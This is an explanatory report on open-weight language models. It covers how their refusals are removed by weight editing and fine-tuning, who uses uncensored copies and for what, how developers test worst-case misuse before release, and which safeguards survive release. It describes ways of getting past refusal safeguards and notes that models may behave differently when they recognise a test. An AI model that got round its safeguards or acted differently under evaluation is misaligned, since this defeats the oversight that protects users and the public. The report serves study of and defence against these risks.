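None of the models in the study had more than about 32 billion weights, so removal is less certain to work at frontier scale and may degrade a model more noticeably. Researchers have removed some refusals from a trillion-weight model, which shows that size alone does not prevent removal. The Palo Alto startup advertises that removal leaves GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding ability unchanged, but it has an interest in saying so.

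Test scores can also miss changes in how a model makes judgements. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and altered models from two families on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse. The altered models made more optimistic decisions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The original models refused none of the 10,800 decisions put to them, so the changes cannot simply be opinions they had withheld by refusing. A company that uses an altered model to assess loans or investments could therefore get worse advice without any drop in ordinary test scores.

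A developer should not count on such damage as a safeguard. Different producers will alter the same model in different ways, and users can try several versions and keep the one that works best. One producer's failed attempt offers little protection if another succeeds a week later.

### Why people want models that do not refuse

Some users are annoyed by refusals of harmless requests. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology, Gizmodo reports. They could not remove the refusals from a hosted model, but they could switch to an open-weight model whose refusals someone had already removed. In Young's tests, 41 of the 42 altered models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the originals.

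*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that a model that refuses to criticise politicians or governments may suppress expression in every product built on it. The models it examined sometimes refused without explanation and sometimes cited the law, company policy or safety. A user who sees only a short refusal can't easily tell why the model refused, or whether another model would have answered.

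Security testers have a different reason. They are paid to attack clients' systems before criminals do, and a model trained to refuse requests for attack code may refuse theirs too. SC Media reports that some security firms find uncensored models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Young cites a test in which removing refusals raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, but raised the share of unsafe requests it complied with from 10% to 47%.

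Researchers use altered models to study how refusals work and what a model could do without them. A scientist at a US counter-terrorism research consortium told WXXI News that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Alice's chief executive said such models can also help catch offenders.

Privacy only partly explains why people use copies without refusals. People who run a model at home can keep medical or legal questions from a company, but they can do that with the unmodified model too. Removing refusals helps only if the original would decline their private questions. Both a lawyer reviewing evidence of a violent crime and someone planning one might need a private model that doesn't refuse.

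People commonly use these models for sexual content, as the directories of uncensored websites also indicate. Several people on X said they had used refusal-ablated models to make pornography, according to WXXI News. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 76 projects for erotic role-play and 16 for erotic stories, which averaged fewer than four stars each. Much of this is lawful writing for adults that a mainstream chatbot might decline. But the same model will also produce material that is illegal in many countries, such as the stories about child abuse in the Financial Times test.

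Criminals and extremists are interested too. On one cybercrime forum, a user wanted help getting a model to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated removal software. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy a named building. WXXI News, which reports both cases, calls this kind of evidence anecdotal, and neither case shows that a model helped anyone carry out a crime.

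People who build criminal tools can sometimes use a model that someone else has already altered. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who offered a hacking assistant and a malware generator, both running on the same widely available uncensored model. The user had added instructions, connections to other software and an interface without changing the model further. It is hard to infer people's motives from the altered model they use, because an erotic chatbot, a security test and a fraud scheme could all run on the same download.

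### The arguments over removing refusals

The developer of the removal software compares AI models to search engines and regards criminal use as a consequence of their being general-purpose tools. The comparison is reasonable for facts anyone could look up, but it fits less well for long conversations, because a model can praise a user's plans and a search engine doesn't. The counter-terrorism scientist told WXXI News that some altered models responded with cheerful praise to a user's plan to build a bomb, and worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

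The developer's second argument is that removing refusals prevents a few large companies from deciding what everybody else may ask, and that restricting the practice would leave unrestricted models only to the powerful. This is a serious objection to badly chosen refusals, particularly on political subjects. It is a weaker reason to remove every refusal, since a person who wants a model to discuss a government's failures does not also need it to explain how to make a poison. Gizmodo similarly calls it reckless to solve excessive refusals by abandoning safeguards. Model developers could weaken the argument by making their models refuse fewer harmless requests, though some users would still object to any company setting the limits.

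Supporters in the security industry argue that defenders have to reproduce attacks to prepare for them. The Palo Alto startup's co-founder told TechCrunch that the company wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media. Critics reply that the same service helps attackers move faster. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared these models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation.

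The disagreement about security testing is partly about who gets access. A service that verified its customers could supply established security firms and turn away anonymous buyers, with little loss to the firms. This compromise doesn't work for downloadable copies, which both defenders and attackers can get. The developer of the software used to make these copies also rejects it in principle, and told WXXI News of efforts to keep the software available even if hubs such as Hugging Face remove the models made with it.

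## Testing what a model could do once its refusals are gone

Developers often report what share of harmful requests a new model refuses. For an open-weight release, that figure is a poor guide to danger because it describes only the version the developer uploads, and someone may publish a copy without refusals the same day. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure what a determined attacker could get out of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

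One of the OpenAI researchers' tests asks detailed questions about creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score measured only its willingness to answer. After the researchers trained the model for misuse, it scored higher than the experts.

Refusal scores are still useful to a company that plans to run the official version unchanged, but a developer judging a release also needs a worst-case test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls testing after hostile fine-tuning a crucial step, and explains that auditors who can only query a model cannot assess what modified versions would do.

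Few developers publish tests of what their models could do without refusals. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four of the paper's proposed evaluation practices for one family, and none of them for most families.

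A full assessment has five steps:

1. Choose the harms to test for and the kind of attacker to assume.
2. Test a version of the model that no longer refuses.
3. Test a version that has had further training for misuse.
4. Compare the results with what people can already do using existing models and other tools.
5. Decide whether to release, using limits set before the tests began.

### Choosing the harms and the attacker

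Developers can't test for every possible harm, so they concentrate on those so severe that a single case could be a disaster. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for such risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss after hostile training in biology and cybersecurity only. They left out self-improvement because the model's ability was far from a dangerous level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

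The framework defines a "High" level of ability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get elsewhere.

How dangerous a model is also depends on who uses it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave the attacker undefined, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. It proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Developers would write this description before testing, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could respond to a worrying result by deciding that no realistic attacker would be so capable.

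Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That is far more than most criminals have, but Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can download what a well-resourced team has made.

METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's methods, noted that the study did not cover attackers with greater resources. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights, without intending to help anyone do harm.

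### The biology tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues first made a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Testing such a version shows whether a low score comes from refusals or from a lack of ability. They then trained the model further in biology and web search, using OpenAI's best methods, which few attackers could match. They did not publish the altered weights.

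The table shows how the model did on the main biology tests after this training. It combines results from the study and from OpenAI's model card. The two sources used slightly different versions of the model.

| Task | Expert score for comparison | gpt-oss after training for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Answer detailed questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Answer questions on practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
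| Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | Below the expert |
| Find the error in an unpublished procedure from an expert's own laboratory work | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the expert |

The model was good at answering questions from written knowledge but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. That weakness matters because a novice following instructions for a dangerous experiment would probably run into problems that the instructions do not mention. The extra training included exercises in finding errors in procedures, but the model still did not match the experts.

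SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the misuse-trained versions scored about as well as o3, which was then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models. They scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

### The cybersecurity tests

For cybersecurity, the researchers used "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on a separate professional-level set. They also placed it in five simulated computer networks, where it had to plan and carry out a complete attack.

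Training for misuse made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and without hints, no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused any of these tasks. Web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

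Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws could keep trying after hundreds of failures, but that many failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

These results date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open-weight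 models had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

Anyone assessing a release now needs new tests and a new set of comparison models. The gpt-oss weights added little to the danger in August 2025 and would add even less today, but a new model at the current frontier could do much more than gpt-oss.

### How the comparisons led to a release

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so a score lower than o3's suggested that gpt-oss was below that level too. The open-weight models served as a baseline because anyone could already download them.

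The versions of gpt-oss trained for misuse performed worse than o3 overall. In biology they were generally the strongest open-weight models, but on most tests at least one existing model scored nearly as well. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, without significantly advancing the frontier.

OpenAI began testing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. OpenAI found that these two models were already capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly raise the level of biological capability in open models. If the testing had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance.

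OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after hostile training. The 2025 paper says the findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of the conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) instead say the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release was limited. Neither version presents the tests as the only basis for the decision, and OpenAI says it also considers likely attackers and available safeguards.

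Scoring below o3 offered only limited reassurance. METR points out that o3 was close to the High level and had beaten the expert scores in three of four biology tests. The exception was the test on published laboratory procedures, so the judgement that a model was below High depended heavily on that test. METR asked for further checks on it, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated the models' scores. OpenAI also added the test on unpublished procedures, where o3 again scored below the experts.

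### The Inkling assessment

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling accepts text, images and audio and has a permissive licence. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company decided it could publish the weights.

The company tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tested for many other kinds of misuse, including with harmful requests in 17 languages that combined text, images and sound. These came paired with similar-looking harmless requests, which makes it possible to tell whether a model recognises harm or refuses anything on a sensitive subject.

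Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive or sabotage the people in charge of it.

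Thinking Machines reports that the testers found no ability in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguards were relevant, they did not find its safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests on weapons and hacking. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models and gave no new help with dangerous tasks. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk because equally strong models were already available to download and defenders already had to deal with them.

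This assessment covers more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study and involved more outside testers. But the worst-case test it describes is narrower, because the company trained the models to comply and does not report training them to become better at biology or hacking. The company also gives no scores and does not name the comparison models, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check how close the results were.

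Thinking Machines does not consider comparison with existing models enough. It also examined whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, could make an existing dangerous ability easier to use, and concluded that neither Inkling model did so to a meaningful extent. It expects to need a different method as its models get closer to the frontier.

### What marginal risk means

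OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, which is a difference between two situations:

marginal risk = risk if the model is released − risk if it is not

A model's marginal risk is the risk its release adds to what attackers could already do with search engines, textbooks, hosted models and open-weight models already in circulation. If attackers could get the same help as cheaply and easily elsewhere, the marginal risk is close to zero, even if the model's answers look alarming on their own. Making this comparison keeps people from blaming a release for dangers that existed before it.

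*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposed a way to estimate marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. The assessor specifies the threat, then examines the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then gathers evidence of the risk the release would add, analyses how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

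Comparing test scores is only part of the assessment, because scores don't measure risk directly. Three extra points on a biology test might make no practical difference, or they might let a novice get past the step where most attempts fail. A model that scores no higher than its rivals could still be more useful to attackers because it runs on a cheaper computer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only factor and that ease of use could matter too.

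Comparing a new open-weight model with a hosted closed model can understate the risk of releasing it. The hosted model may already have the same abilities or stronger ones, but its provider can watch for misuse and close accounts.

### The ratchet objection

A rule that limits the marginal risk of each release can still allow a large total increase, even if marginal risk is measured accurately. Suppose the highest-scoring open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and developers agree to release a new model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the highest existing score. Five developers then release models, each scoring 3 points more than the last (43, 46, 49, 52 and 55). All five pass, yet the highest score has risen by 15 points. If the first new model had scored 55, it would have failed.

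Under this rule, each release raises the baseline for the next, and nobody can lower it by recalling the weights. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows how the baseline can rise even while a developer is testing. This can happen without anyone cheating or making a mistake, because each developer can truthfully report that its own model added little.

In the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues compare this to the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils. They argue that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 50 would have stopped the fourth release, even though it was only 3 points better than the third. Wallace and colleagues also say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases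 does not make open models dangerous.

A stable limit can still change. Tse and colleagues argue that how much risk is tolerable depends partly on society's defences, such as the checks that companies make before supplying synthetic DNA. Better defences could justify a higher limit, but other developers' release of stronger models could not justify one on its own.

### Does withholding one model change anything?

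Developers have a serious reply to the ratchet objection. If equally capable models are already available, withholding one more will hardly hinder attackers, but it will deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model. Thinking Machines followed this reasoning in its decision on Inkling.

The reply is convincing when the existing models are equal to the new one, including in cost, ease of use, and the languages and kinds of input they handle. But it does not justify the small increases in the example, where every model was better than anything already available. A developer whose model scores 52 cannot use the reply if the closest existing model scores 49.

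It is often plausible that somebody else will soon release a similar model, because the best open-weight models now closely follow the best closed ones. Withholding a model may then only delay the spread of its abilities, but that delay has some value. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a few months may be enough to repair many of the flaws that a new model could find. Developers can also make the prediction come true if they all release their models because they expect a competitor to do so.

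The decision to release therefore matters most for the first model to pass a dangerous level of capability. Once its weights are in circulation, a second developer with an equally capable model can fairly argue that withholding it would achieve little. Because the first developer can't make this argument, it needs stronger evidence before releasing.

### How worst-case tests can mislead

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and a real attacker might manage more. Wallace and colleagues say their training data were limited and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their supporting software was fairly simple. They suggest that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have helped the model more. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in many other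 ways, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly.

For these reasons, a high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that fails a dangerous task might succeed with better preparation. Even extensive testing may not show whether a model has a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, as the threat-actor taxonomy recounts.

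The tests also use substitutes for the harm itself. Most of the biology questions put to gpt-oss were harmless questions about difficult laboratory steps, and the simulated networks were simpler than those of real companies. Trials in which novices attempt a task with and without a model's help would give more direct evidence, but they take longer, and researchers cannot ethically let anyone complete the most dangerous tasks. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

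A test result that was accurate on release day can also become outdated, because people build better software around the same weights and running them gets cheaper. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At the lower price, 367 runs would cost about $440, so the cost of making hundreds of attempts is no longer much of an obstacle. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the training, the model's access to tools or the planned form of release changes. Testing after publication can give defenders warning, but it can't change the decision to release the weights.

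Developers usually put more effort into drawing out their own model's abilities than those of its competitors. Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for misuse and compared it with open-weight models that had not been trained this way. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that the release added little risk. But they did not find out how dangerous the other models could become. If the same training would have made those models much more dangerous too, the absolute risk was higher than the comparison suggested.

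### Who checks the developer

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe, so it matters whether outsiders can check the tests. Outside reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss study made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, one of the reviewers, made 17 of the 22, including six that it considered urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and partly addressed the other.

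METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked for suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, but it had to remove a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the published version.

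OpenAI only partly addressed one urgent recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how close gpt-oss came to those thresholds, or whether OpenAI would apply the same ones to its next open-weight model.

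Outside testers with early access, such as those who examined Inkling and the security partners who tested GLM-5.3 before its weights were published, can find problems a developer has missed. They are less of a check on the final decision if the developer chooses them, sets their task and summarises their findings. METR suggests that developers publish their risk thresholds and keep them the same across releases. If new tests require changes, it proposes that developers share the updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

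## Safeguards meant to survive release

If tests suggest that a model would be dangerous without its refusals, the developer can still change it before publishing it. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model so that later changes work less well, or defend the refusals against the methods people use to remove them. The evidence is strongest for leaving material out. None of these measures stops an attacker with enough time, data and computing power.

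### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that someone who can edit the weights can remove it. If the developer removed documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, the model has much less knowledge of that subject to expose. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which requires suitable texts as well as computing power.

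In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full data and filtered text related to biological threats out of the data for the others.

The researchers' software searched every document for specialised terms such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the main part of the data, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the last part of training, they compared this method with one in which a small language model checked the flagged documents and kept those that used the terms but had no hazardous content. Adding this check reduced the share of documents removed from about 9% to about 5%, and it used less than 1% of the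 computing power that training required.

To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice exam on biology that is harmless but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46% on this exam, when random guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

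On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology did not fall. The researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, in 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the main alternative protection.

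O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the texts may be harder to get than the computing power. The collection of texts and exams they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make, so an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Nobody has yet established how much hazardous text an attacker would need.

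### What a filtered model can still look up

Filtering does not help when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on a 1,000-question biology test when given passages that contained the answers. Adding another defence helped, but no combination resisted every attack the researchers tried.

How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could just read it, so the model may add little. But finding and understanding the passage is often the hard part for a novice. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than non-experts, and suggest that the same may be true of models, though they knew of no direct test of this in large models. If they are right, a model that never learned virology would also be a worse research assistant to someone planning an attack.

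The *Deep Ignorance* models were also small, handled only text and had no training as chat assistants. Rathi and Radford (2026) provide some evidence on the effect of size in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, so an article on farming could stay in the data without its sentence about vaccines.

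Filtering out individual tokens worked better than dropping whole documents, and both methods worked better as the models grew. The largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as much text as in a model that had learned the subject and then undergone "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget.

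Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model ignorant of a subject can still recognise dangerous questions about it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions normally. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so a crude filter could make a model less useful even outside the filtered subject.

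Both studies are encouraging, but GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times the size of the largest model in either. Larger models may also learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in few documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a laboratory technique if its training data never described them. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests, which do not depend on particular facts. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

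The filter also has to cover enough of the surrounding field. According to Casper and colleagues, protection can last if the filter removes a whole scientific domain, but not if it removes only a niche topic within one. Filtering this broadly is acceptable for dangerous virology, because most users never ask about it. But the model also loses some knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford found that removing medicine slightly reduced their models' knowledge of biology. A developer building a model for vaccine researchers might reasonably refuse to accept that loss.

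Filtering is harder for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Both have to find a flaw in a program before they can exploit or repair it. Much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming, and programming is one of the main reasons people download these models. A developer could filter out guides to specific attacks, but a model that programs well might be able to reconstruct much of what they contain. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering, and *Deep Ignorance* did not test it. Until someone tests it, the developer of a strong coding model has little basis for claiming that filtering has made the model safe to publish.

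Even in biology, the success of data filtering depends on how well the developer does it. Casper and colleagues interpret the worst-case tests of gpt-oss as showing that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective, although filtering worked in a similar field in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference is hard to explain because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how they checked the result.

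Casper and colleagues examined ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned choosing training data for safety, in some cases in one to three sentences, and some of those passages were about later training rather than pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal information, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. A reader who sees "we filtered our data for safety" in a model card should ask which subjects the developer filtered.

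### The Stable Diffusion precedent

Stability AI is a rare example of a company that has published open-weight image models trained both with and without a filter for adult content. It released the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, after training them on web images that included pornography and child sexual abuse material. Those versions became the main tools for making fake sexual images of real people. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2.0, released that November, but it appears to have trained on such content again for SDXL, released in July 2023.

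In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the altered versions of each on Civitai, a hub popular with people who make images and video. The last column of the table is calculated from the ratios they report.

| Version | Adult content in the training data | Altered models tagged as sexual | Other altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
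| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

Searches for sexual images showed the same pattern, with 128 results for version 2.x and at least 179,000 for version 1.x. Anyone could have fine-tuned version 2.x to make such images, but few people did.

The table also shows that the number of other altered models fell by almost 99% for version 2.x, so most of the drop in sexual models reflects the version's general unpopularity. The filter explains part of that unpopularity, since Reddit users complained about the missing content and said people had abandoned the model because of it. Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may also have contributed. The ratio of sexual to other models, which fell from 0.49 to 0.20, may be a fairer measure of the filter's effect.

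Users who disliked version 2.x could also keep using version 1.x. The filter made one model much less useful for abuse, but it may have done little to reduce the total number of abusive images. The filter would have protected more people if the company had applied it to the first version.

Alibaba's video model Wan shows that having a filter is not enough. The company reported screening all of its training data for sexual content but gave no details. Yet Wan models made up 62% of search results for sexual video models on Civitai and a related archive, compared with 41% of results for other video models. Alibaba did not reply when the researchers asked how its filter worked.

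### Training that makes later changes harder

A developer has to plan filtering before pre-training, so it can't protect a model that already exists. In tamper-resistant training, the developer trains a finished model further to try to make restoring a harmful ability or removing the refusals much harder. Some methods simulate an attacker's changes during training and adjust the weights to make those changes less effective. Others try to disrupt the internal activity that harmful answers depend on.

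A good safeguard must also leave the model useful and let honest users fine-tune it. If an accountancy firm cannot adapt the model to its own documents, it loses one of the main benefits of open weights. A safeguard that survives fine-tuning would also help such a firm, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

Researchers usually measure resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a model withstands before the unwanted behaviour returns. They also count examples, tokens, computing power or effort, which makes results hard to compare. A developer can make a safeguard look stronger by testing it against a weak attack or by stopping the test early. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only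 several hundred steps.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a common test meant to make such comparisons fairer. It applies nine kinds of tampering to each model and searches for the most damaging version of each kind. A separate program then scores the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

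The test counts an attack only if the altered model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge exam. Without this condition, a model would look dangerous if it complied with every request, even if it was so badly damaged that its answers were wrong. None of the 21 open-weight models that Hossain and colleagues tested, including five with added defences, kept its refusals against every kind of tampering.

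*TamperBench* measured whether models still refused, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether they had dangerous knowledge. A model trained on filtered data could agree to help with a weapon and then give useless advice, failing the first test but passing the second. For a developer worried about biological weapons, a model's lack of knowledge is more valuable protection than its refusals.

Some results for image models are better. Kamachee and colleagues describe an unlearning method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content but still let the model learn from harmless pictures. Developers have been slow to adopt such methods, or at least to report them. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten model families and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in the documentation for any of them.

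### Misleading the software that removes refusals

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a newer defence that targets only refusal removal. It adds a strong false signal to the model's weights. Someone who tries to locate and suppress the refusal mechanism then suppresses this decoy instead, and the real mechanism keeps working.

One run of the defence takes about two minutes on a single data-centre chip, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the defences that retrain the model, but a developer needs several runs to find good settings for each model. The defence does not slow down the finished model.

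The researchers tested the defence most thoroughly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. After standard refusal removal, the unprotected model complied with 85% of harmful requests and the protected one with 1.8%. Protected versions of five models from other families also stayed below 10%. Against a widely available removal tool that automatically searches for the most effective changes, the defence reduced compliance from 89% to 18%. One of the retraining defences reduced it to 1.3%.

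The protected Llama lost about one percentage point on a general knowledge exam and refused a few more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A further adjustment corrected the extra refusals, but compliance after the automated attack then rose slightly, to 22%.

Muhamed and colleagues report that the protected model complied with up to 65% of harmful requests when attackers kept adapting to the defence, and that even the best retraining defence allowed 58%. They also assumed that the attacker does not fine-tune the model, but a producer whose usual software fails could switch to fine-tuning, which is also cheap.

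The researchers also assumed that the attacker has no copy of the model from before the defence was added. They suggest that hubs and other distributors could protect models before passing them on, but if the original is already public, a producer can start from that copy. The defence is therefore most useful to a developer who applies it before the first upload.

The results are recent and come from the people who designed the defence. Many earlier defences did worse in outside tests than first reported, so a developer should have someone else attack the protected model before relying on it. If the results hold up, the defence would mainly affect casual producers who run free software and upload whatever it produces.

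### How mature experts consider these methods

In a survey published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, Casper and colleagues describe data filtering as effective in some fields and tamper-resistant training as mostly unproven. They raise the possibility that training after pre-training can never bury some kinds of knowledge deeply enough. They also question whether resistance to even thousands of fine-tuning steps would deter many people, because running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. With enough fine-tuning on enough data, they write, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards.

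Researchers, companies and government institutes reached a similar view at a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, held to agree on international priorities for AI safety research. They considered filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, but added that researchers do not yet understand which abilities it works for. They judged that attempts to make models permanently forget dangerous knowledge had generally not worked well. They recommended that developers share filters for material such as weapons protocols and child abuse images, since no company gains by keeping it in its data. They also gave more weight than the year before to preparing society for misuse, because prevention has gaps.

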